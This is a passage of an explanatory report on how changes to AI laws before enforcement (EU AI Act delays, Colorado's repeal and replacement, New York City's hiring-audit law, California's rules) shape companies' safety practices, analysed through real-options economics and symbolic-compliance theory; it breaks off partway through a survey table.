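# How Changes to AI Law Before Enforcement Affect Companies' Safety Practices

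## What counts as churn in AI law, and which safety practices are at stake?

Several laws on artificial intelligence changed before companies had to obey them. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. Most of the act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, which companies use in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit or build into certain regulated products. The EU has since postponed these high-risk rules. In the United States, New York City passed a law on hiring software in 2021. Colorado passed a broad act on AI and discrimination in 2024 and has since replaced it. California's privacy regulator approved rules on automated decisions in 2025, after cutting them back in draft.

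Legislative churn means repeated change to a law before or soon after companies must obey it. It can affect safety practices because companies have to prepare before a law takes effect. A company that hired testers to meet a new duty must decide what to do with them if the duty is postponed or repealed. Another company may have expected the change and hired nobody, or only written a policy.

### From passage to enforcement

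After legislators pass a statute, an agency usually writes implementing rules to turn the statute's general duties into instructions, and standards bodies may write technical standards for the same purpose. The duties then bind companies from the application date, which American lawyers call the "effective date". Enforcement begins when a regulator or court acts against a company for breaking a duty that already applies.

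All of this happened with New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor test them every year for race and gender bias, and must publish the result. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, the city enacted it in late 2021, and the responsible department then held two rounds of rule-making and postponed the start twice. Final rules came in April 2023 and the duties applied from July. Enforcement has been limited. The department depends on complaints and has no power under the law to look for violations itself. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller audited the department's work and judged it "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). So a company can be under a legal duty for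 years without any effective check on whether it complies.

Churn can strike at any of these points, and it takes several forms.

**Delay** moves the application date and leaves the duties unchanged. In August 2025, Colorado's legislators moved their act's start from February to June 2026, as StateScoop reported. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules and took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to apply. The official reason was that the technical standards and the national authorities were late.

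**Amendment** changes the duties themselves. The same EU regulation softened a staff-training duty that had required companies to ensure their staff understood AI well enough. Companies must now take measures to support that understanding, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. Churn isn't always deregulation, though, since the regulation also added a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent.

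Duties can also change while an agency is writing the rules, even if the statute stays the same. California's privacy agency significantly narrowed its draft in May 2025 and adopted that version in July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). In August 2024, the agency's consultants had estimated that the rules would cost businesses an average of $1.0 billion a year over ten years. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* for the final rules puts the ten-year total at $4.8 billion, about half the earlier estimate. A company that built to the early draft may have prepared for duties that the final rules don't impose.

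**A court stay** stops enforcement without repealing the statute. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block Colorado's act in April 2026, and on 27 April a magistrate judge approved a pause that both sides had requested. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the state's attorney general from investigating or punishing violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's upcoming request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement act from the same legislative session. Because the order goes by the date of the violation, a company that was unprepared to comply appears to be protected from the attorney general for its conduct during the pause, even if Colorado later wins.

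**Repeal and replacement** happened in Colorado the following month. The legislature removed the duty of care against discrimination, risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the privacy advocacy group EPIC. The new act centres on notices, correction of wrong data and human review. It applies from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's suit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The attorney general's rules on what companies must disclose after an adverse decision are due by the same day, so companies could get the details with no time left to act on them.

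**Threatened preemption**, the prospect that federal law will displace state law, can influence companies even if no state statute changes. Republicans have sought a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which would affect every state at once. The Justice Department has also joined xAI's case on constitutional grounds. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes this as the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's executive order of December 2025. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie, quotes the order's policy of a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". Unlike a postponed law, a threat of preemption gives companies no new date to plan around.

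### The practices, and what each one costs

AI laws require a fairly stable set of practices, though no single law requires all of them. How exposed each practice is to churn depends on whether the company pays for it mainly at the start or every year, and on whether the work is reusable or law-specific. Reusable work keeps its value if the law changes, while law-specific work has value only under one legal text. Most practices are a mixture.

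| Practice | When the cost falls | Reusable part | Law-specific part |
|---|---|---|---|
| System inventory: a list of the AI systems in use and their purposes | Mostly once, then upkeep | Nearly all of it | Legal labels such as "high-risk" |
| Written policy | Mostly once | Rules on who approves what | Clauses that track one statute's wording |
| Impact assessment: a documented study of possible harms and the steps against them | Mostly the first year, then updates | The analysis | Prescribed format, filed summary |
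| Testing before release | With every release | Test data, tools, skills | Measures fixed by one law |
| Human review of decisions | Every year, rising with the number of appeals | Trained reviewers with power to reverse a decision | Deadlines, and who may appeal |
| Monitoring in use | Every year | Logs and alerts | A compulsory template |
| Incident reporting | Some every year, more with each incident | Detection and internal records | Form, deadline and recipient |
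| Outside audit | Every year, where the law says so | Data preparation, any faults found | The prescribed test and its publication |

The best official figures on when compliance costs fall come from California. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated the costs of the agency's draft rules. They put a firm's first risk assessment at $6,768, for 120 hours of work. They put its automated-decision duties at $21,874 to $32,810, for a software developer working four to six hours a day over 60 working days. In both cases they expected later years to cost 15 to 30% of the first. These estimates are rough, because they count only work beyond what existing law required and the percentages are assumptions that nobody had yet checked against real companies. In its statement for the final rules, the agency also estimated higher costs at first, with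 a typical business spending up to $65,312 initially and then $20,431 a year.

If most of the cost of a safety practice comes at the start, a company that has not started saves most of the money by waiting, while one that has already paid saves much less by stopping. The saving from not starting is one source of the option value of waiting. This pattern fits assessments and policies better than testing or human review, because each new release requires more testing and each new appeal requires more review.

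Savings from reusing earlier compliance work are harder to estimate. Behnke and colleagues expected that firms already complying with the EU's data protection law or with Colorado's laws would have done some of the work California requires. They could not say how much, so they assumed the same cost for every business. One expected saving came from work done under the Colorado AI Act's duty to manage discrimination risk, which Colorado has since repealed. That work may still help companies comply in California, but companies that never did it now have one less reason to start.

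The same practice can also shift along the scale. The original EU act let the European Commission impose a template for developers' plans for monitoring high-risk systems after sale. The 2026 amendment replaced that with a voluntary template, due by September 2027, partly so that each developer could fit monitoring to its own organisation. A plan built around a company's own products is more likely to stay in use after the next amendment than a compulsory form.

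California's filing duty is one of the more law-specific practices. By April 2028, covered businesses must send the regulator a summary of their risk assessments and an attestation that they completed them, as *California Finalizes Pivotal CCPA Regulations on AI, Cyber Audits, and Risk Governance* explains. The attestation has no use beyond this filing, though the assessments could serve other purposes.

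New York City requires yearly outside audits of hiring systems for bias. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) points out that the city did not specify whether auditors should use real applicants' data or invented résumés, or how large a difference between groups is unacceptable. Hiring systems also change continuously between audits, and it remains unclear when a change requires a new one. An audit can therefore satisfy the law even if it describes a version of the system that the employer no longer uses.

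### Who has to do the work

A deployer uses an AI system in its own business, such as an employer that screens applicants or a bank that scores borrowers. Its safety work is mostly inventory, notices and human review. The developer that built the system is better placed to test it and document its limits. Colorado's new act divides duties in a similar way. According to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must give deployers technical documentation and tell them of material changes, while deployers must notify consumers and offer human review after an adverse decision. Both must keep records for at least three years.

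The split leaves deployers dependent on their vendors. New York put its audit duty on employers alone, although most of them lease their tools and the vendors hold the training data an auditor would need. If vendors stop preparing documentation because of churn, deployers that want to continue their safety practices may be unable to.

Frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models, are a separate case. Their characteristic practice is to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy stating what dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. These companies can also fall under the ordinary rules. For example, xAI sued to challenge an act about hiring, housing and credit.

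### What would show that a practice is durable

A durable practice has staff, a budget and records, and continues after the legal pressure behind it weakens. Its opposite is symbolic compliance, in which a company creates policies and job titles that suggest it is obeying the law but doesn't change what it does.

Each part of the definition suggests a sign to look for. People whose jobs include the work should still hold those jobs after a postponement. The money should come from a regular budget, since a one-off compliance project ends with its deadline. Logs should continue past the abandoned deadline. Some decisions should also have come out differently, such as a release held back, a tool withdrawn, or a rejected applicant reconsidered. Changed decisions deserve the most weight, because a committee can meet for years, with minutes and a budget, and alter nothing, but they are also the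 hardest sign for an outsider to see.

Research on companies supports this emphasis. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how people in industry handle fairness, privacy, safety and related concerns. It concludes that such work lasts longer when companies build it into product reviews, model evaluations and launch gates, where someone can stop a release. It also calls for named owners with staff and the authority to make decisions. More than 120 of the studies mention companies giving this work lower priority than other AI development.

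The law can even reward symbolic compliance. Deng and colleagues cite research on American anti-discrimination law, where vague mandates led firms to set up procedures that courts then accepted as evidence of diligence, whether or not the firms' conduct had changed.

### Why the evidence is hard to read, and how to rank it

Much of what researchers know about companies' AI practices comes from asking their employees. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and 28 used surveys; only two ran controlled experiments. A manager who says in a survey that her company will be ready for the EU act is reporting what it intends and perhaps hopes to do.

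Safety practices are also hard to study from outside, because companies rarely publish their internal processes. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after New York's law began to apply. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers a tool only if the employer gives its output decisive weight, and the employer makes that judgement itself. An employer with no audit on its website might therefore use no such tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might have run an audit and kept it private on legal advice. The paper's title refers to this condition, in which outsiders cannot tell a breach from an exemption. Nearly all the published audits also met the usual American rule of thumb for discrimination, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most-selected group's.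 This may be because the tools were fair or because employers with bad results posted nothing.

Changes in technology also make the law's effect hard to isolate. Deng and colleagues found that fairness testing was mostly improvised in studies before 2022 and more often routine in studies from 2023 on. They also report that companies often wrote policies and funded staff before any enforcement because they expected regulation, an effect that churn could undo. But companies were adopting better free testing tools in the same years, and generative AI was raising new problems, so the law's share of the change is unknown. Their search for studies ended in August 2025, before companies could react to the EU's postponement or Colorado's repeal. They add that generative AI and the frontier developers remain under-studied.

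Evidence on whether practices survive churn therefore varies a good deal in strength. From strongest to weakest:

1. Studies with a comparison group, which set companies that faced a legal change beside similar ones that did not. Only these can separate the law's effect from everything else that happened in the same years.
2. Repeated observation of the same companies or people. One researcher in Deng and colleagues' review interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. This catches change but leaves its cause open.
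3. Records of conduct at a single time, such as published audits, official filings and inspections.
4. Interviews and surveys by independent researchers, which are good on motives and weaker on conduct.
5. Companies' own statements and law firms' client notes. The notes are reliable on what a law demands, but they record what lawyers advise, and clients may do something else.
6. Surveys by vendors of compliance software, who gain customers when companies look unprepared.

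The evidence at the top of this list comes mainly from older rules for power plants, finance and privacy, where researchers had years of data and firms to compare. Evidence about AI law is mostly in the lower half. A careful result about power plants may not apply well to software that changes every month, so each result's relevance matters as well as its rigour.

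## Why would a firm wait, and when does it pay to start early?

A company preparing for an AI law that may change is much like one deciding whether to build a factory in an uncertain market. It can spend now and risk wasting the money, or wait to learn more and risk being late. Economists analyzed the factory decision in the 1980s, and most of their reasoning also applies to compliance. Sociologists who study how employers respond to law have a rival explanation, in which companies adopt measures that look like compliance but otherwise carry on as before.

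### Spending that a company cannot take back

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1983) gave an early formal account of why firms wait. It traced some of the swings in the business cycle to how companies time investments, weighing the extra returns from committing early against the information gained by waiting. The working-paper version (Bernanke, 1980) starts from two assumptions. The first is that investment is irreversible, so a company that has built a machine tool can't turn it into something very different without a ruinous loss. The second is that useful information keeps arriving, so the company can learn by waiting, but waiting means lost output or higher building costs.

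Bernanke concludes from these assumptions that a company should invest now only if delay would cost more than the probability that next period's news will make it regret investing, multiplied by the expected size of that regret. The right to invest later therefore has a value, called the option value of waiting, much like a financial option to buy a share at a set price. A company gives up that right when it commits. A project with a positive expected profit can therefore still be worth postponing, even for investors who don't mind risk.

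When a company decides whether to invest now or wait, only possible bad news matters, because good news would not make it regret having invested. Economists such as Maoz call this the "Bad News Principle". For a company facing an AI law, the bad news would be that the law is scrapped after the company has paid to comply.

Waiting also makes sense only if the uncertainty is likely to clear up soon. A court ruling due in three months meets this condition. An open-ended threat of federal preemption fits less well, although the threat still lowers the odds that a state law will ever apply.

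Bernanke's main example is an energy-importing economy after foreign exporters form a cartel. At first investors doubt that the cartel will last, so they keep building energy-intensive machines. As its survival becomes harder to predict, they stop building machines altogether, even though every available machine would earn a positive return and idle money earns nothing. Once the cartel looks permanent, they spend their savings on energy-saving machines all at once. Compliance spending could follow the same pattern, pausing while a law's future is uncertain and surging once it is settled.

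*Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994), the first detailed book on this approach, applies it to hiring and product development as well as equipment. This matters here because safety work consists mostly of people's time.

Doubt about whether a policy will last can discourage investment as a tax does. Rodrik (1989), in *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries*, calculated the size of this effect for investors who fear that a government will reverse an economic reform. He assumed that moving capital into a newly favoured industry and back out would waste three-quarters of its cost. Offsetting a 10% chance of reversal would then take a subsidy of 7.5 percentage points on investors' returns, and offsetting a 20% chance would take 15 points.

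In theory, uncertainty can have a large effect on when a company should invest. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under reasonable assumptions a company should wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. Real investment seems less sensitive to uncertainty than that. Pindyck and Solimano, in *Economic Instability and Aggregate Investment*, compared developing and industrialised countries and found that uncertainty reduces investment, as the theory predicts, but only moderately.

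### A worked example

Suppose that preparing for a law now costs C. If the law falls, a share s of that spending keeps its value, because the company can use the work for something else. A company that waits pays nothing if the law falls. If the law applies, it pays R, which covers doing the work in a rush plus any penalties it can expect. Call the probability that the law applies p. Preparing now is cheaper on average when

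p × R > C × [1 − (1 − p) × s]

The same condition can be written as p × (R − C) > (1 − p) × (1 − s) × C, which is Bernanke's rule applied to compliance. The left side is the expected extra cost of being late. The right side is the chance that preparing turns out to be a mistake, multiplied by the money it would waste.

If C = 1 and R = 1.5, preparing late costs 50% more than preparing early. If none of the work is reusable, the company should prepare early only if it thinks the probability that the law will apply is above 0.67. That threshold falls to 0.50 if half the work is reusable, and to 0.29 if 80% is. So a company that expects the law not to apply may still benefit from starting on the reusable work.

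The thresholds move a good deal with R:

| Cost of being late (C = 1) | None reusable (s = 0) | Half reusable (s = 0.5) | Mostly reusable (s = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| R = 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| R = 3 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Long lead times raise R. A company that needs a year to collect test data and train reviewers can't do it properly in the last two months before enforcement, so it has to pay for outside help, break the law for a while or withdraw the product. A postponement lowers R for companies that haven't started, because it gives them more time.

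Weak penalties also lower R. If a company expects to ignore the law and seldom get caught, R can drop below C, and preparing is then never worthwhile under the formula, even if the law is certain to apply. New York City's hiring law may come close to this, since the city acts only on complaints. In such cases the formula slightly understates the value of preparing, because it counts the reusable share of the work only if the law never takes effect, while a company that never does the work misses those benefits either way.

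### Why the mix of practices should change

A company can decide separately when to start each part of its safety programme. Suppose it plans to spend 60 on work that is 80% reusable, such as an inventory and a testing routine, and 40 on filings and prescribed audits that have no other use. Doing either part late would cost 50% more. At p = 0.9, the company starts both early. If repeated changes to the law then lower p to 0.4, only the reusable work is still worth starting early, so the company cuts its early spending from 100 to 60. If it had treated the programme as a single block, the threshold would have been p = 0.51, and it would have stopped all the work.

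Churn should therefore change the mix of practices more than the total. This prediction holds only when doubt is moderate, because in this example a company drops both parts if p is below 0.29 and keeps both if p is above 0.67. It also holds only if the company can separate the two kinds of work and reusable work makes up most of the budget.

A company may even pay extra for flexibility. Bernanke raises this possibility for technologies that cost more but have several uses. At p = 0.5, waiting costs 0.75 on average, so a law-specific process costing 1 isn't worth building early. A version that is 80% reusable is worth building early at any price below 1.25.

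Research on ordinary investment fits this pattern. Teisberg (1993), in *Capital Investment Strategies under Uncertain Regulation*, modelled why electric utilities had been delaying investment and choosing smaller plants that took less time to build. In a related model, Teisberg (1994) found value in short lead times and in being able to delay or abandon construction. *Corporate investment decisions under political uncertainty*, a study of German companies, found investment ratios 10.5% lower in years with a state election. Investments to expand capacity, which are hard to reverse, fell, while other investments didn't change. The companies also anticipated the uncertainty when they made their plans and hardly revised them afterwards. If AI companies do the same, a researcher who looks only for cancelled projects will miss the ones that managers never proposed.

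### What the simple calculation leaves out

The formula assumes a company can only estimate p, but companies also try to change it, as xAI did by suing over Colorado's act. With R at 1.5, lobbying that cuts p from 0.6 to 0.4 lowers the expected cost of waiting from 0.9 to 0.6 times the cost of preparing. A company that has waited would therefore gain from that lobbying if it spent less than 30% of the cost of preparing on it.

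A company can put pressure on a regulator by not preparing for a rule. *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, by Gersbach and Glazer, analyses environmental rules that work only if companies first invest in cheaper ways to comply. By refusing to invest, a company may force the regulator to drop the rule. Gersbach and Glazer find that a pollution tax may not solve this problem but tradeable permits can. Their argument probably applies better to a few large AI developers, or to an industry acting together, than to one employer among thousands.

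Companies' preparation can also affect whether a law survives. In Rodrik's account, businesses that have invested in response to a reform lobby to keep it, while a weak response makes reversal more likely. Expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling. If most companies expect an AI law to survive, they prepare and have a reason to defend it, but if most expect it to be reversed, legislators hear that nobody is ready.

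Repeated delays also weaken belief in the next deadline. Bernanke represents an investor's belief as an urn of marbles, and the same model can be adapted to deadlines. The share of white marbles represents the belief that a law will apply on time, so an urn with three white marbles and two black ones gives a belief of 0.6. Each deadline that legislators keep adds a white marble, and each postponement adds a black one. One postponement lowers belief to 0.50, and three lower it to 0.38. By then, in the example with R at 1.5, work that is half reusable is no longer worthwhile, though work that is 80% reusable still is. If the urn started with thirty white marbles and twenty black ones, a single postponement would barely change belief. AI law is new and companies have seen few deadlines kept, so each delay may weaken their belief considerably.

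American coal generators had a similar loss of belief about a pollution rule. *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang, 2022) estimates that the chance they gave to the rule being enforced fell to 43%. But a delay can strengthen belief if it gives regulators time to fix the problem that caused it. Once the EU's late technical standards and national authorities are in place, companies may find the new date for its high-risk rules more credible than the old one.

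Competition makes early work riskier. If the law is dropped, a company that prepared has spent money that its rivals saved, and they can undercut its prices. If the law applies, the rivals should end up paying more. But a regulator that finds most of an industry unprepared may be lenient with all of it, which lowers R for everyone who waited. A company's best choice therefore depends partly on what it thinks its competitors are doing.

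The final law may also differ from the version a company prepared for, as happened to companies that followed California's early draft. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the final text will make the company redo all its law-specific work. With R at 1.5, the threshold for purely law-specific work rises from 0.67 to 0.91, while the threshold for work that is 80% reusable rises only from 0.29 to 0.32. If the chance of redoing the work reaches 50%, doing purely law-specific work early never saves the company money. Waiting is then efficient for the company, and postponing paperwork does little harm to anyone else. But the calculation leaves out the job applicants and borrowers whom earlier testing might have protected.

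Bernanke's model leaves out some reasons to start early. One, which he mentions as a possible extension, is that work can produce information that waiting doesn't. For example, a company that lists its AI systems finds out how many the law would cover, and so what compliance would cost. There can also be business reasons. In *Regulatory Uncertainty*, Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009) studied companies covering 80% of Germany's power generation industry while the future of European emissions trading was unclear. These companies didn't necessarily postpone investment. Their motives for investing were to secure resources that gave them an advantage, to make better use of resources they already had, and to relieve outside pressure.

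Companies also tend to keep practices they start early. In Rodrik's model, investors who have moved into a new industry stay there after a small reversal, because moving back would cost more than it gained. Safety practices that cost most in the first year could work similarly. A company with a working assessment process needs only a modest yearly benefit to keep it after the law is dropped, while a company that never began needs enough benefit to justify the full starting cost. Two companies with the same doubts about the law today could end up with different practices because one started a year earlier.

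### Symbolic compliance

A company can also choose a course between doing the work and not doing it. Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, found employers doing this when she followed the personnel practices of 52 organisations during and after the civil rights movement in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990). Many set up formal grievance procedures for non-union employees, although none of the civil rights laws required it. She counted only written procedures that let an employee appeal to at least two higher levels, which excluded vaguer "open door" policies.

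Edelman argues that a new law gives employees and the public new grounds for criticising an employer. The employer then needs to comply, or at least appear to, with as little disruption to its work as possible. A grievance procedure serves both purposes. Large organisations, those close to government and those with specialised personnel departments were more exposed to this pressure.

According to the summary in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, her 1992 article identified three features of a law that encourage such a response: ambiguous terms, a focus on procedures, and weak enforcement. Civil rights law banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out for themselves what counted as compliance. They created offices and job titles, and other organisations copied those that survived legal challenge.

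The evidence most directly relevant to safety practices concerns what happened inside those offices. *Internal Dispute Resolution*, a 1993 interview study by Edelman and two colleagues, found that the people who handled discrimination complaints tended to treat legal rights as part of management's interests. They understood the law as a general standard of fairness, consistent with good management.

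Courts could reward employers for having compliance procedures. According to a review of Edelman's 2016 book *Working Law*, judges first mentioned employers' procedures in their opinions, then treated them as relevant to whether an employer had broken the law, and eventually accepted their mere presence as evidence of compliance. Edelman points out that nearly all American companies now have anti-discrimination policies, but women and minorities remain underrepresented and tend to earn less.

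Several AI laws have features on Edelman's list, and New York's hiring law has all three. Changes to a law before enforcement add to the ambiguity, because a company may not know which version of a duty it will face.

The earlier calculation can also include symbolic compliance as a third choice. Suppose a written policy costs 0.1 and lowers R from 1.5 to 1.2 because a regulator treats it as a sign of good faith. For purely law-specific work, the policy alone is the cheapest choice when p is between 0.33 and 0.75. For work that is 80% reusable, it is never the cheapest. Under these numbers, symbolic compliance mainly displaces work that has no other use.

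The theory has weak points. Continuing inequality doesn't prove that grievance procedures failed, because nobody can observe how unequal those workplaces would have been without them. Edelman herself wrote that it would be very difficult to separate the wish for legitimacy from the wish for efficiency or control. A procedure that begins as a gesture may also later be run by staff who take it seriously, so legal scholars have asked when symbolic structures become effective. Hoffmann and colleagues found that companies' responses to outside pressure could also serve their business, so pressure needn't produce empty gestures. A vague duty might even give some employees, such as privacy officers, more influence if they can persuade managers that only thorough work is safe.

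### What each account predicts

The three accounts lead to different observations:

| | Waiting | Selective building | Symbolic compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the law's fate is open | Little spending of any kind | Inventories and testing go ahead; filings and prescribed audits stop | New policies, committees and job titles |
| When a date becomes firm | A rush of hiring and contracts | Law-specific work joins existing processes | Little change unless enforcement gets stronger |
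| After repeal | Little to keep | Testing and logs continue | Policies stay, because they cost little |
| Decisions about products | Change once the law is certain or in force | Some change before then | Don't change |
| Companies that act first | Those with long lead times | Those that can use the work elsewhere | Large and publicly visible ones |

Some of these explanations are easy to confuse. If a company keeps a policy after a law is repealed, that fits both selective building and symbolic compliance, and only evidence of whether the policy changed the company's decisions would distinguish them. The few published audits found in New York are fewer than we would expect from symbolic compliance, but the law may not have applied to many of the employers that published none.

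Testing that continues after a repeal doesn't settle the matter either, because customers may demand it whatever the law requires.

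## How did firms respond when the EU postponed its high-risk AI rules?

When the EU postponed its high-risk AI rules, legislators kept most of the duties but gave companies 12 to 16 more months to meet them. Surveys suggest that European employers had made little progress towards compliance before the change and were about as far along a year later. A specialist news service reported that companies slowed their compliance spending while the new date was undecided.

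### Why the original date failed

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties applied later. Companies had until 2 August 2026 to meet the duties for "stand-alone" high-risk systems, such as hiring software. They had a year longer for high-risk systems built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices and toys.

The act states its high-risk requirements in general terms. For example, a system must be accurate and robust, and a person must be able to oversee it. The technical detail is meant to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a developer follows such a standard, regulators presume that its system meets the matching legal requirement. Without a standard, each developer has to decide how much accuracy or documentation is enough, and the regulator may disagree.

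The standards were late. *From Obligation to Specification* (Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews with 23 organisations that complained of tight timelines, high costs and uneven participation in the committees that write the standards. Start-ups and small companies had the most trouble. National governments were also late. Only eight of the 27 member states had announced their AI regulators by August 2025, according to Littler's *2025 European Employer Survey Report* (2025).

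Companies told the Commission about these problems in a series of consultations. The German text of the Commission's later proposal, which the Bundestag published, mentions missing standards and guidance, as well as delays in naming national authorities and the bodies that certify some systems before sale. Companies also lobbied for more time. Slaughter and May's *AI Act changes* describes "intense lobbying" to delay the high-risk duties, which the law firm counts among the act's most onerous.

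The European Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025 in its *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The proposal was part of a wider package that would also change the GDPR, the EU's data protection law (PwC, *EU's Digital Omnibus offers AI regulatory relief, but questions remain*).

### Eight months with more than one possible deadline

The proposal had no legal force until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it. August 2026 therefore remained the legal deadline for another eight months, although companies had good reason to think it would change. If the negotiations had run past that date, the duties would have taken effect with no standards in place.

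Under the Commission's plan, the duties for stand-alone systems would apply six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support was ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. For systems built into products, the notice period would be 12 months. So a company with a stand-alone system had to plan for August 2026, for December 2027, and for any date in between at six months' notice. A developer that needed a year to collect test data and document its system would have had to start before it knew the deadline.

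The link to standards would have spared companies from having to meet a duty before anyone had explained how, but it made planning difficult. The BVDW, a German trade association for the digital economy, welcomed the link in principle but complained that it created considerable uncertainty. It asked for a binding timetable and for assurance that the Commission couldn't start the compliance period by publishing guidelines alone, which suggests that companies didn't trust the Commission to judge when support was ready. Bertuzzi (2026), in *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry*, reported that some member states also questioned the Commission's discretion to shift deadlines, while others suggested fixing the problem retroactively.

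Parliament and the Council both rejected the Commission's conditional mechanism and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). For stand-alone systems, they chose 2 December 2027, the latest date the Commission's plan allowed. Companies could therefore plan around a known date.

The drawback of a fixed date is that the duties take effect even if the standards aren't ready. In the final regulation, the European Union tells the Commission to have the supporting measures ready "in due time", but the duties no longer depend on those measures being ready. If the standards are late again, companies will face the problem they had in 2026, and legislators will face the same pressure to postpone.

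The law's content was uncertain as well as its timing. The Commission had proposed removing companies' duty to train their staff in AI, which was already in force. Parliament insisted on keeping a weaker version, so a company that cancelled its training in November would have misjudged the outcome. Parliament also wanted to move all the product safety laws into a lighter regime, in which most of the act's high-risk duties don't apply directly. A maker of medical devices could still hope for this change in March 2026, but by the summer the final text had limited it to machinery.

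Negotiations between Parliament and the Council almost broke down at the end of April, according to Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* (2026), but the two sides reached a political agreement on 7 May. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June (Council of the European Union, 2026). The EU published the regulation on 24 July, and it took effect three days later. Legislators shortened the usual waiting period because the old deadline was close.

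Some companies seem to have reacted long before the outcome was clear. In January 2026 Bertuzzi, writing for the regulatory news service MLex, reported that the proposal was slowing compliance investment, leading companies to reprioritise resources, and unsettling people in the new profession of AI governance. This is the most direct evidence that companies paused, and it matches Bernanke's prediction that investors hold back when they expect useful information soon. But a news report from January can't establish how common the slowdown was or whether spending recovered after May.

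Lawyers' advice was more cautious than firms' behaviour. Even after the May agreement, the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) suggested that employers might want to prepare for the original deadline because the act requires so much work. In March, Kilian (2026) had told the German parliament that many European technology companies were very unsure how to put the act into practice. Germany's bill to implement the act was then two weeks old.

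### What moved and what stayed

The new dates leave much of the act unchanged. The table's sources are the regulation and Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026).

| Duty | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| New bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
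| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems new to the market | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties, stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

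The separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began in August 2025, also kept their date.

Late guidance didn't always lead to a postponement. Just before the transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, Bitkom, Germany's main digital industry association, complained that the official guidance on them had only just appeared. It said this effectively left companies no time to prepare, despite the two-year transition. The duties still applied on schedule, except that companies had four extra months to start marking content from existing systems.

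The delay also gave developers more time to launch exempt high-risk systems, 16 months more in the case of stand-alone systems. The act doesn't cover a high-risk system that is on the market before the duties apply, unless its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The amendment clarifies that one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model.

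High-risk systems released before December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, so some developers may find it cheaper to launch early and leave the design alone than to prepare for the rules. Even a safety improvement could bring all the duties into force for a product if it counted as a significant change. The effect may be small for software that changes often, since it could lose its exemption quickly.

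Other changes affected which systems count as high-risk. An AI feature that only assists users or improves a product's performance no longer counts as having a safety function. A manufacturer that had already prepared such a feature for certification may not have needed to. The Commission also has until August 2027 to specify where existing product safety law makes some of the act's duties unnecessary. Manufacturers know their deadline but not yet all their duties, so they still have a reason to wait before starting law-specific work.

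One amendment lets developers use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, to find and correct bias if no other data is adequate and they meet strict safeguards. Legislators made it apply before the high-risk duties so that developers could test for bias while they prepared for those duties.

### What companies reported before and after

Several surveys indicate roughly how far companies had got. The earliest useful baseline is Deloitte's *Umfrage AI Act 2024* (2024), a German poll that the consultancy commissioned as the act entered into force. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, surveys European companies every year, and did so shortly before the Commission's proposal and again just after the regulation took effect (Littler, 2026). While the deadline was still in doubt, Lai and colleagues surveyed people who turn legal duties into software requirements. Ethisphere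 (2026), which benchmarks companies' ethics programmes, asked ethics and compliance teams about their own use of AI.

| Survey | When | Who answered | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 24 July to 14 August 2024 | 500 private-sector decision-makers who deal with AI and had heard of the act | How intensively is your company dealing with the act, on a scale from 1 to 5? | 49% little or not at all; 26% intensively or very intensively |
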